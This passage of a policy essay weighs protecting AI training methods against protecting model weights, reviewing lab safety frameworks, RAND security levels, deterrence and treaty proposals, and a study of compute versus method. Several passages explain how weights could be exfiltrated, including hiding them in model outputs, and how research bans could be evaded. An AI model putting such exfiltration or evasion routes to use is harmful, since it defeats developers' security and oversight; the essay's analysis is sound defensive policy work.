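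Independent discovery changes the result much more. If the rival would soon have found 30 of those 40 leaked units on its own, the protected laboratories keep an advantage of only 63, barely more than 60. Aschenbrenner's 10 per cent is also an illustrative figure that he did not measure. Compartmentalisation could slow research by more than that if it stops researchers from helping colleagues with problems they have already solved.

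The collective-action problem is only partial. Leaks help American competitors as well as Chinese ones, so each company has a commercial reason to prevent them. Anthropic restricted knowledge of its compute multipliers without waiting for its competitors. But a company has much less reason to pay for defences against a foreign intelligence service if its competitors don't, so Aschenbrenner's case for government action is strongest for those defences.

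### The forecast of a leak by mid-2026

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner forecast that American laboratories would develop the key breakthroughs for AGI within 12 to 24 months and "promptly leak them" to the Chinese Communist Party. The 24 months ended in June 2026.

The most obvious candidate for such a breakthrough is the use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with a paper on how it had trained the model. Within eight months of Aschenbrenner's essay, a Chinese laboratory had a working version of the kind of method he wanted to protect.

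The dates do not show how DeepSeek got the method. Theft is possible, but so is independent work, especially since o1's release had shown that the approach was worth pursuing. Dubach takes R1 as evidence that methods spread through papers and reverse engineering. Amodei described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as the leading American ones, which suggests real skill, but neither his view nor Dubach's rules out a leak.

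The other evidence is no more decisive. Aschenbrenner cited the arrest of Linwei Ding as probably "the tip of the iceberg", but Ding took his files before the forecast period began, and they mostly described chips and the systems that connect them. The essay also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who believed that China was downloading all American AI research every night but called this his own assumption. A lack of known thefts does not prove the forecast wrong either. The forecast cannot be scored because Aschenbrenner did not specify which breakthroughs would count or what would show that they had leaked.

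R1 is a better test of his claim that Chinese laboratories would be stuck at the data wall without American secrets. If DeepSeek developed its reasoning method independently, that claim was wrong, and stricter security at OpenAI would have delayed DeepSeek very little. If DeepSeek relied on leaked details, stricter security might have delayed it by months or longer.

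## The case for guarding weights first, and what company and government plans say about methods

Aschenbrenner would protect methods first, but most published plans for protecting advanced AI start with weights. Much of their approach comes from RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights.

### Why RAND started with weights

RAND described weights as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. A thief who copies the weights benefits from the developer's algorithmic insights without having to understand them.

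Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, told VentureBeat that he worried more about future models than current ones. He thought models might well have "significant national security importance" within two years. This was a reasonable forecast. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the highest danger level for cyberattacks in its safety rules.

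RAND also wanted developers and policymakers to share a vocabulary. Officials could not tell from general security standards whether a laboratory could withstand a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, so RAND defined five security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5. Each level matches the attacker with the same number on RAND's OC scale. The insight security levels of 2026 follow the same design.

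Weights are easier to defend than methods partly because a company can find them. RAND advised developers to keep all copies of their weights on a small number of monitored systems and to reduce the number of people who can read them. A manager can check whether both have been done, but she can't count how many of her colleagues know a training method.

The number of places that hold a model's weights can grow quickly, because a company with many customers has to load them onto thousands of chips, often in several data centres. OpenAI pointed out in May 2024 that weights have to be online to be useful. Encryption protects a stored file well, but ordinary chips must decrypt the weights to calculate with them.

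The size of the weights file also helps the defender. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 on outbound traffic from the systems that hold its weights. Suppose a company allows only 100 kilobytes a second to leave. Copying two terabytes would take about 230 days, and by then the developer might have a better model. A thief could shrink the file to a quarter of its size by storing each number less precisely, which would reduce the time to about 58 days but lose some quality. At the same rate, the kilobyte of valuable insight that Dean imagined would take a hundredth of a second to copy.

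A limit like this is hard to apply to a popular service, because its answers alone take up a lot of bandwidth. A service that produces 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, averaging four characters each, sends out two terabytes of text. A thief who controlled the servers could try to hide pieces of the weights in that text. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. Its stated purpose is to detect tampering, but such a check should also make it harder to hide weights in the outputs.

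The best argument for guarding weights first is the risk of misuse. Someone who stole a dangerous model's weights could run it on rented chips, possibly within days, and the developer could not block their requests or close their account. Few groups have the resources to turn a stolen method into a model, so far more could do harm with stolen weights.

Outside auditors can also check how well a company guards its weights by inspecting the access list, measuring the limit on outbound data and hiring a team to attempt a theft. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities that could run finished models and withstand attacks by leading states, using strict internal partitions and hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. RAND thinks developers could build them now with proven technology. These designs suit finished models because customers need only the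 answers, whereas researchers developing the next model have to see and change how it works.

A company can improve its protection of weights and demonstrate the improvement, which is a good reason to start with weights. An audit can show that the controls exist and have survived the attacks the testers tried, though not that they would stop a determined state. The argument is strongest for someone who wants to prevent misuse and weaker for someone who wants to preserve a lead, because secure weights prevent only its sudden loss.

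### What Anthropic promises to protect

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, treats security almost entirely as a matter of protecting weights. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, recommends that all frontier developers have security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could help a well-funded team create new biological weapons or that could automate AI research. The policy describes the danger as "theft of model weights". Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 unilaterally, because the policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry.

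The policy mentions training methods as something to remove from public documents. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models and may redact technical details of its training to protect intellectual property. Outside reviewers who see the full text must not disclose confidential details, such as a model's architecture.

The policy also includes an example that shows how much methods matter. To explain what doubling the speed of AI progress would mean, Anthropic imagines a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows ninefold, with better methods contributing as much as the added computing power. These figures are illustrative. The policy's security recommendations don't give methods comparable attention.

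Anthropic was more explicit in October 2024, when it published a non-binding plan to restrict employees' access to sensitive material, including "training techniques and hyperparameters". Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as how strongly each example changes the model. The plan called for several clearance levels and for dividing access by type of asset. It fits Amodei's 2023 account of restricting knowledge of compute multipliers.

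Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard also excludes some of the people best placed to leak methods. The standard, which the company first applied to a model in May 2025, aims to stop most attackers from stealing weights. That month Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from its scope, having already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to this risk. That reasoning is sound for biological misuse but not for protecting a lead, which a single senior employee could shorten by explaining a method to a competitor.

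Anthropic now plans to monitor its own staff much more closely. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals updated on 19 October 2026, includes the goal of keeping central records of all its critical development work and having AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Such monitoring could catch an engineer who copied documents, as Linwei Ding did, but it would miss a conversation over dinner. The records would also be worth stealing, because they would hold in one place much of what is now spread across teams.

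Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who receive complete Risk Reports, from all staff with regular clearance to a promised minimum of 200. Anthropic explained that some information is sensitive enough to need tighter compartmentalisation as the company grows. The restriction weakens a safety check, because Anthropic relies on employees who read the full report to object if the public version is misleading.

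### A pause that depends on a lead

Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The one exception, in a footnote, was that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to build an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

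Version 3.0 replaced that promise in February 2026, a change Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic's explanation, repeated in version 3.4, is that a careful developer may make the world less safe by stopping alone, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

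Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a comfortable lead, which it defines as having, or being about to have, a model that automates AI research, with "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then hold back development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The second is when every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then delay until it matches them.

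Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best, but it does not promise to pause in such a race.

Leaked methods can move Anthropic from the first situation into that gap. Suppose Anthropic believes it is a year ahead and stops for six months to test a new system, but a careless competitor has learned enough of its methods to be only four months behind. The competitor catches up after four months, with a third of the planned testing still to do, and the commitment lapses then if it hasn't already. If Anthropic had known its lead was only four months, it could have tested the most dangerous capabilities first.

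The possibility of undetected leaks could weaken the commitment even if no leak has occurred. The commitment requires clear evidence about competitors, which is harder to get when methods can spread without a trace. A cautious executive might conclude that a competitor could be close and that the condition therefore does not apply. The policy doesn't define "soon" or "a significant lead" in months, so Anthropic's leaders would have to judge whether the condition is met while under commercial pressure to keep going.

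This clause concerns a lead over any competitor, including other American companies. The measures Anthropic describes in most detail protect against theft, but a researcher can lawfully leave for a competitor in the same city, and securing the weights does nothing to slow that. The clause may also matter soon, because Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027.

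### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High in any of these areas needs security controls that meet the High standard. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and controls. The thresholds are based on what a model can do, with no separate provision for training methods or the people who know them.

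OpenAI's promise does not depend on having a lead. But the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall risk does not increase, The Decoder reported. A leak could make that happen sooner by helping a less careful developer build such a model.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was adding monitoring, introducing safeguards earlier in development and using more computing power to understand how its systems reason. These changes concern control over models, and would limit what employees can tell competitors only as a side effect, if at all.

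Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the most explicit about its scope. It covers Google DeepMind's models, and it defines security measures for misuse as those that prevent anyone from removing the weights or altering them without permission. Under that definition, a leaked training method is not a security failure. But according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version raised the standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. An insider programme designed for weights might also deter an employee from copying documents about methods.

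Google allows itself to judge its security adequate if it matches or exceeds what other developers give similar models. Equally weak protection across the industry could pass that test. Google reasons that some measures do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them, since a thief can steal from whichever company is least protected. The same is true of methods, because if three laboratories know a technique, a foreign intelligence service needs to recruit someone at only one of them.

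### The White House plan and Amodei's essays

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, describes AI as a race for global dominance. The plan aims for a lead but does not specify how long it should be or what the United States would do with it. It relies mainly on faster innovation, more data centres and power, exports of American technology to allies, and tighter enforcement of chip controls.

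One passage of the plan covers the security of American AI companies, including their talent and intellectual property as well as their systems. The plan calls for defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with developers against risks that include hackers and insiders. This is broader than the companies' focus on weights and could cover a researcher recruited by a foreign state. But the plan does not define which intellectual property matters or set a standard for protecting it. It also encourages open-weight models, so the government does not regard every model's weights as a secret.

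Amodei made a more detailed argument for a lead in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one. The coalition would secure its supply chain, build quickly and limit adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It could then offer a share of the benefits to countries that accepted its terms.

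Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings. One remedy is to deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment, which Amodei thinks would give democracies enough of a buffer to build AI more carefully. Leaked methods could shrink that buffer even if the chip controls worked.

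Amodei knows that methods leak, and has warned about secrets that fit in a few lines of code, but his proposals for law have concentrated on weights. He asks for security standards to protect model weights in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In its June 2026 proposal for federal legislation, Anthropic (2026) put unauthorised removal of a model's weights first in its definition of a critical safety incident.

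In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI summarised its three steps as independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. A slowdown among American companies is easier to accept if foreign competitors are far behind, and leaks would help those competitors catch up during the slowdown. The evaluators would also increase the number of people who know a company's methods. Anthropic expects to give them deeper access to internal information than outside evaluators normally get, and plans to publish a proposal by mid-December on how governments can support such access.

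| Plan | Need for a lead | Weights | Methods as an asset | People who know the methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy and roadmap | One of two commitments to delay requires it | Main security concern | Redacts them; restricted staff access in a 2024 plan | Monitors staff and limits who sees full Risk Reports |
| OpenAI's framework | None, but may adjust to competitors | Security controls from the High level upward | Absent from its thresholds | Absent from its thresholds |
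| Google's framework | None, but may match competitors' security | Central to its definition of security | Outside that definition | Insider measures, aimed at weights |
| White House plan | Aims for dominance | Encourages open-weight models | Intellectual property, undefined | Help for companies against insiders |
| Amodei's essays on a democratic lead | Central | Secondary to chips | Secondary to chips | No central proposal |
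| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Makes a slowdown less risky | Outside its three steps | Outside its three steps | Evaluators would add to their number |

The most important contrast is in Anthropic's row. Anthropic has tied part of its safety policy to having a lead, but its security recommendations leave out leaks of training methods, which are one of the main ways to lose that lead. Google and OpenAI can defend their focus on weights by pointing out that their frameworks exist to prevent severe harm and do not depend on staying ahead.

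### Why the plans concentrate on weights

The companies guard weights first largely because they wrote their frameworks to prevent catastrophes, and a stolen model can cause one much sooner than a stolen method can. One sign of this is that Anthropic says developers under a credible safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. A company worried mainly about its competitive position would not make that exception, since a competitor that follows every safety rule can still take its customers.

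Another well-supported reason is that methods are hard to secure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that it is generally impossible to isolate an insight as a single digital object. A company that promised to secure its methods could not easily prove it had succeeded. This explanation comes from RAND's experts, however, and the three companies do not give it as their reason for leaving methods out.

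Developers also had a ready-made standard for protecting weights but none for methods. Anthropic cites RAND's SL4, and Google's new level builds on RAND's SL2. RAND did not publish its levels for insights until 20 July 2026, twelve days after version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect and three months after Google's latest framework. The missing standard may explain why the companies left methods out, but that is an inference from the dates. OpenAI's rewrite is a fair test of this, because OpenAI now has a published scale for insights that it could use.

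Lawmakers have reinforced the emphasis on weights. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights, so they have to write about weights whatever else they protect. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice. Legislators may have chosen weights for the same practical reason that RAND did, since a file of numbers is far easier to define in a statute than valuable know-how.

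The burden of protecting methods probably also helps explain why they get less attention. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, protecting insights from capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolation soon. It did not publish the productivity figure. This is good evidence that the burden affects how quickly Anthropic adopts strict security, but weaker evidence that it explains why Anthropic's policy gives methods less attention.

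The companies may also protect their methods without saying so publicly. The public has reason to demand a promise about weights, because a stolen model could hurt millions of people who have no say in the company's security. A company already has a financial reason to protect its methods, since their theft would hurt it first. Anthropic says it removed details from its public roadmap to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. A public framework that barely mentions methods therefore does not show that the company neglects them, but readers cannot check whether its private measures work.

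The culture of open research may also be part of the reason companies guard weights before methods, though there is less direct evidence for this. Many AI researchers trained in universities where they built their reputations by sharing results, and a laboratory that forbids them to talk about their work may struggle to hire them. Guarding weights creates no such conflict, because few researchers expect to keep a copy of a model. This reason does not appear in the three companies' frameworks, and the growing secrecy of the leading laboratories suggests that they will restrict sharing despite this culture when enough money is at stake.

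Fear of discriminating by nationality is the least documented explanation. Many researchers at American laboratories were born in China, and any serious effort to keep methods from the Chinese state raises the question of whether to treat them differently. Treating them differently could break employment law, insult loyal staff and drive some of them to the competitors the company fears. A limit on outbound traffic avoids the problem because it applies equally to everyone. This reason for concentrating on weights doesn't appear in any of the companies' published frameworks, though a company that had it in mind would be unlikely to write it down.

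## The case against resting a plan on secret methods

Some writers on AI policy think a plan should not depend on keeping methods secret, and they give two reasons. One is that laboratories have few secrets worth stealing. The other is that knowledge spreads no matter what the laboratories do, so a plan has to work without a lead.

These reasons have different consequences. If laboratories have few valuable secrets, a leak gives away little, and a country could still stay ahead by having more chips. A plan that depends on a lead could then survive, and only the effort spent on guarding methods would be wasted. If methods are valuable and always spread, each leak gives away a lot, and any lead based on methods keeps shrinking. Some supporters of a ban on AI research hold the second view and reject the first, and they want a ban because they think new methods are so powerful.

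### How much insiders know

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post from May 2026, he estimated what he was missing by not working at a leading AI company. He thought a job with access to one company's private information would be as useful as a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise learn, roughly 2.5 months early. The AI company staff he asked gave a similar median answer.

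Shlegeris is an unusually well-informed outsider. He talks to researchers at the leading companies all the time, and some occasionally tell him things that look like leaks of important proprietary information. Someone without those contacts would gain more from the job. His figure therefore measures what is still private after researchers have talked, and it could be small because a lot has already leaked.

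He ranks methods as the least important kind of inside knowledge, behind how companies train models to behave safely and what unreleased models can do. He doubts that companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. His own footnote weakens this evidence, because developers probably trained many open-weight models by distillation, which copies some of a better model's ability but not its methods. The gap in methods could therefore be larger than the gap in ability.

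Shlegeris does name some secrets that mattered. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. OpenAI also had an early lead in applying reinforcement learning to the chains of thought that reasoning models write. That work, called Q*, existed by November 2023, ten months before OpenAI released o1. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about it. OpenAI staff also learned early that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains, a disappointing result that a researcher could pass on to a new employer in one sentence.

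The estimate concerns information that helps make AI safe, not information that helps build a model. Shlegeris thinks none of the publicly known architecture changes since GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, matters much for understanding whether AI systems will do what their developers intend. A company paying for a training run would value many of those changes highly. So he could be right about the 2.5 months, and Amodei could still be right that some secrets are worth $100 million. Shlegeris also calls his 2.5-month figure a guess and would like someone to do a proper survey.

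He expects the inside advantage to shrink at first, because competition forces companies to release models soon after finishing them. It could then grow much larger if one company pulled ahead because its AI systems were speeding up its research. That company would feel less pressure to release anything, gossip might stop, and two months would bring far more progress. Plans that depend on a lead are designed for that period, so an estimate from 2026 is a weak reason to stop guarding methods.

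### Preparing for capabilities to spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, argues that dangerous capabilities will spread and that governments should use the time before they do to prepare. She is writing about the use of AI by terrorists and other attackers.

The best model costs more to train every year, but once a developer has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner notes that something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. An attacker who wants help with a biological weapon needs only a model that has reached a fixed level of ability, so a government can't keep such a model from attackers for long by watching the few companies that train the largest ones. Toner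 compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching large stockpiles, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could repair the software that runs power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already made the general case that controlling which systems exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

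Toner proposes nothing aimed at researchers who know the methods, and her plan doesn't depend on them keeping the methods secret. Leaks would still use up some of the buffer. Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train when the leader first reaches it, and better methods cut that cost by two-thirds each year. A group with $10 million that always had the leader's latest methods would have to wait about 25 months to train it. If its methods were always eight months behind, it would have to wait about 33. Constant leaks would therefore shorten the defenders' preparation time from about 33 months to 25.

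The real buffer may be much shorter. In tests of cyber capabilities, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models in 2025 lagged the best closed models by six to ten months. The lag has since narrowed to between four and seven months, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of withholding an AI system. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the newest jumps in ability, such as the one in Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* adds that the gap between release dates is not the same as how long a particular attacker has to wait. A sophisticated attacker may find a substitute through another channel, while a defender needs one that is legal to use.

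Mythos Preview is also a test of whether defenders use the time they get. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would withhold the model from the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. It gave selected technology companies access through Project Glasswing so that defenders could get ahead before others had similar models, as CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* recounts. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that Mythos and other new models helped people find more software flaws, and find them faster, but that repairs did not speed up to match. A head start like this does little good if defenders lack the staff to fix the flaws they find.

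Governments may also be slow to pay for the preparation. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* favours resilience over attempts to stop AI spreading, but blames the lack of investment in resilience on sclerosis in the American federal government. It also argues that politicians can more easily justify restricting a few AI companies than changing society at large.

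Toner admits that very fast progress could overwhelm her plan, particularly if several new threats arrived within a few years. She also excludes the danger that AI systems escape human control. Her argument is of little use to a developer that wants a lead so it can stop and test a dangerous system, because better vaccines and safer power grids don't help determine whether the system is safe.

### Deterrence instead of a lead

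Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. To prevent misuse, they propose tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models and adding safeguards to the models. They deal separately with competition between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

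Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another. If one state aggressively tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because sabotage is relatively easy.

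Deterrence of this kind does not require secret methods, because a rival can attack a data centre whatever the engineers inside it know. Leaks might make deterrence more stable, since each state has to judge how close the others are to superintelligence, and employees who talk are a good source of that information. If the United States kept its laboratories as secret as Aschenbrenner wants, China would have to guess at their progress and might strike too early.

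The plan offers less protection against a researcher who takes a method abroad. Toner describes its information security as restricting access to weights, which would not stop such a researcher. Chip controls would limit what the researcher's new employer could do with the method, but less so as methods became more efficient. A project that needed only a small cluster would also be harder for a rival to find and sabotage.

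*Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls deterrence a promising alternative to a race, but warns that it could escalate. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, a state could deter them only by threatening to fire missiles at a data centre, which risks nuclear war. Some security measures against theft, such as isolating a data centre from outside networks, would also protect against sabotage. Better protection for weights and methods could therefore make MAIM more dangerous.

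### Restricting the research itself

A treaty could limit computing power, research or both. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, focused on computing power. Governance researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, think a treaty with that focus would leave too large a gap.

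In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement for a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They also doubt that adaptation would be enough, because some attacks may remain much cheaper than any defence. Even where defenders could eventually win, attackers might get the new capability before defenders finished the repairs.

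Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. It also requires any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, to operate in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the banned amount. If methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 27 days. A single breakthrough could do more damage, since the transformer alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. MIRI's researchers value methods as highly as Aschenbrenner does, but they want nobody to discover them, while he wants American laboratories to do so in secret.

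The draft is the only one of these proposals that deals directly with people who already know the methods. It would bar governments from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, and require them to punish anyone who carried it out. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, monitor where they were employed, and station auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. They cite as a precedent a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

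None of this makes a researcher forget what she knows. The draft can still work to some extent, because inspectors would block a large training run no matter who knew how to do it. But it also has to stop people from inventing new methods, which is harder because inspectors can't see a researcher thinking about one or discussing it with a friend.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, responds with 28 possible verification mechanisms. Several detect when someone uses an idea, so inspectors don't need to know what researchers are thinking. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so researchers eventually need a large cluster to test them. Inspectors could review the code for every training run on monitored clusters and look for undeclared methods. This would also keep a secret project from using those clusters to exploit a discovery.

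Small experiments would still escape the limit on chips. Scher cites a 2025 study which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable, and they are less than half the size that the 2025 draft would allow outside monitored facilities. Someone could therefore do much of the work on new methods without breaking the limit, then wait for a chance to use those methods.

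Scher would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find such people. He suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Officials could also search computers and notebooks, since most researchers record their experiments. He includes lie detectors but acknowledges that their reliability for screening is unproven.

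Scher expects a legal ban by itself to stop much of the research, because most researchers and investors obey the law. He guesses that effort on the most advanced AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate depends partly on people still doing the research, since AI systems are easier to copy and hide than people. He is uncertain whether countries could verify a ban, and warns that governments could misuse its mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate science.

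There is still a case for secrecy under a ban. Scher proposes that laboratories secure their existing methods so that covert projects start further behind. He expects this to delay such projects at first but give no lasting assurance.

### What a few months could be worth

People who want a lead can accept that methods spread and still try to slow the spread. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead over China to gain negotiating leverage and time to manage risks. They also recommend work on resilience and on technology to verify agreements, so they are not relying on the lead alone.

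A month's delay matters more when AI is improving faster. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as AI systems automate AI research. If progress became five times as fast, a 2.5-month delay would cover about a year of progress at the current pace. But secrets would also go out of date sooner, and a follower whose own research had sped up might rediscover them quickly. The delay would matter most if only the leader had sped up.

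Faster research would not necessarily speed up safety work. If a developer has to watch a system for three months to see whether it behaves well, a lead of 2.5 months is too short, however much progress it represents. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano says developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more when it matters most.

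Toner also wants some delay. She supports keeping the newest models private for a time, and says that a policy of preventing China from stealing them is not far from her own view. Her plan works better than one that depends on a lead if the delay is shorter than expected. If a government expects ten months and leaks reduce that to four, power companies and hospitals lose six months of preparation but keep the repairs they have already made. But a laboratory whose lead runs out during a pause must cut its tests short or fall behind.

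## How much of a lead is method and how much is computing power

A leaked method shortens a lead only to the extent that the lead came from methods. If a laboratory is ahead mainly because it has ten times as many chips as its rival, it keeps that advantage even if a researcher joins the rival and shares everything she knows. If the two have similar numbers of chips, she could pass on most of the lead in her first few weeks.

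In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to try to measure how much method and computing power each matter. They wanted to know whether leading developers have private techniques that give them a lasting advantage, or simply train larger models.

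### What the secret sauce study measured

For each model, Mertens and colleagues needed a test score and an estimate of the computing power used in training. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and are adjusted for lucky guesses. They estimated computing power as six operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) for each token of training text.

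They then fitted a regression, which splits the differences in scores among several possible causes:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log<sub>10</sub>(training compute) + period effect + company effect + model effect

The log-odds of a score *y* is the natural logarithm of *y*/(1 − *y*), so a score of 50 per cent has log-odds of zero. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to take a model from 50 to about 69 per cent. The period effect measures progress shared by the whole field, and the company effect measures any advantage that a developer keeps across all its models. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

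Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores and company effects explained 14 to 18 per cent. Almost half of the variation was specific to individual models.

Compute mattered much more among the best models. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored highest in the first period, at 30.2 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored highest in the last, at 84.6 per cent. Mertens and colleagues attributed 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's to compute, and they summarise the share at the frontier as 80 to 90 per cent.

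They also converted each company effect into the amount of compute it would save. Microsoft was about 61 times as efficient as small developers, and Nvidia was about level with Microsoft. DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers.

### Why the figures do not conflict

An efficiency advantage of 61 to 1 is compatible with the finding that compute explains nearly everything at the frontier. The 61 is a ratio of computing power, and the compute used for the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the same period. In the regression, the 61-fold saving adds 1.4 to the log-odds of a score and the 5,000-fold growth adds 2.9.

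Microsoft's advantage is over small developers, which include many non-profit groups. Leading companies differ much less from one another. Moving from Meta's company effect to OpenAI's adds only 0.3 to the log-odds, equivalent to roughly doubling the compute. The 14 to 18 per cent is lower than the 61 might suggest because it is a share of all the variation in the sample, which includes models whose training compute differed more than a thousandfold.

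The estimates are weakest for the companies whose secrets matter most to a lead. The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to distinguish those companies statistically from small developers. These three publish little about their training, so Mertens and colleagues had to use compute estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for many of the companies' models.

GPT-4.5 is one of those models, and it scored much worse than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its supposed size. It may have been inefficient, or the website's figure may be too high, in which case the study overstates compute's contribution. Mertens and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the website's estimates, which made DeepSeek's V3 the top model. The components printed for that comparison do not add up to the printed total, but the two models' scores imply a rise of about 1.8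 in log-odds. Compute would account for 1.5 of that, which still makes it the main cause.

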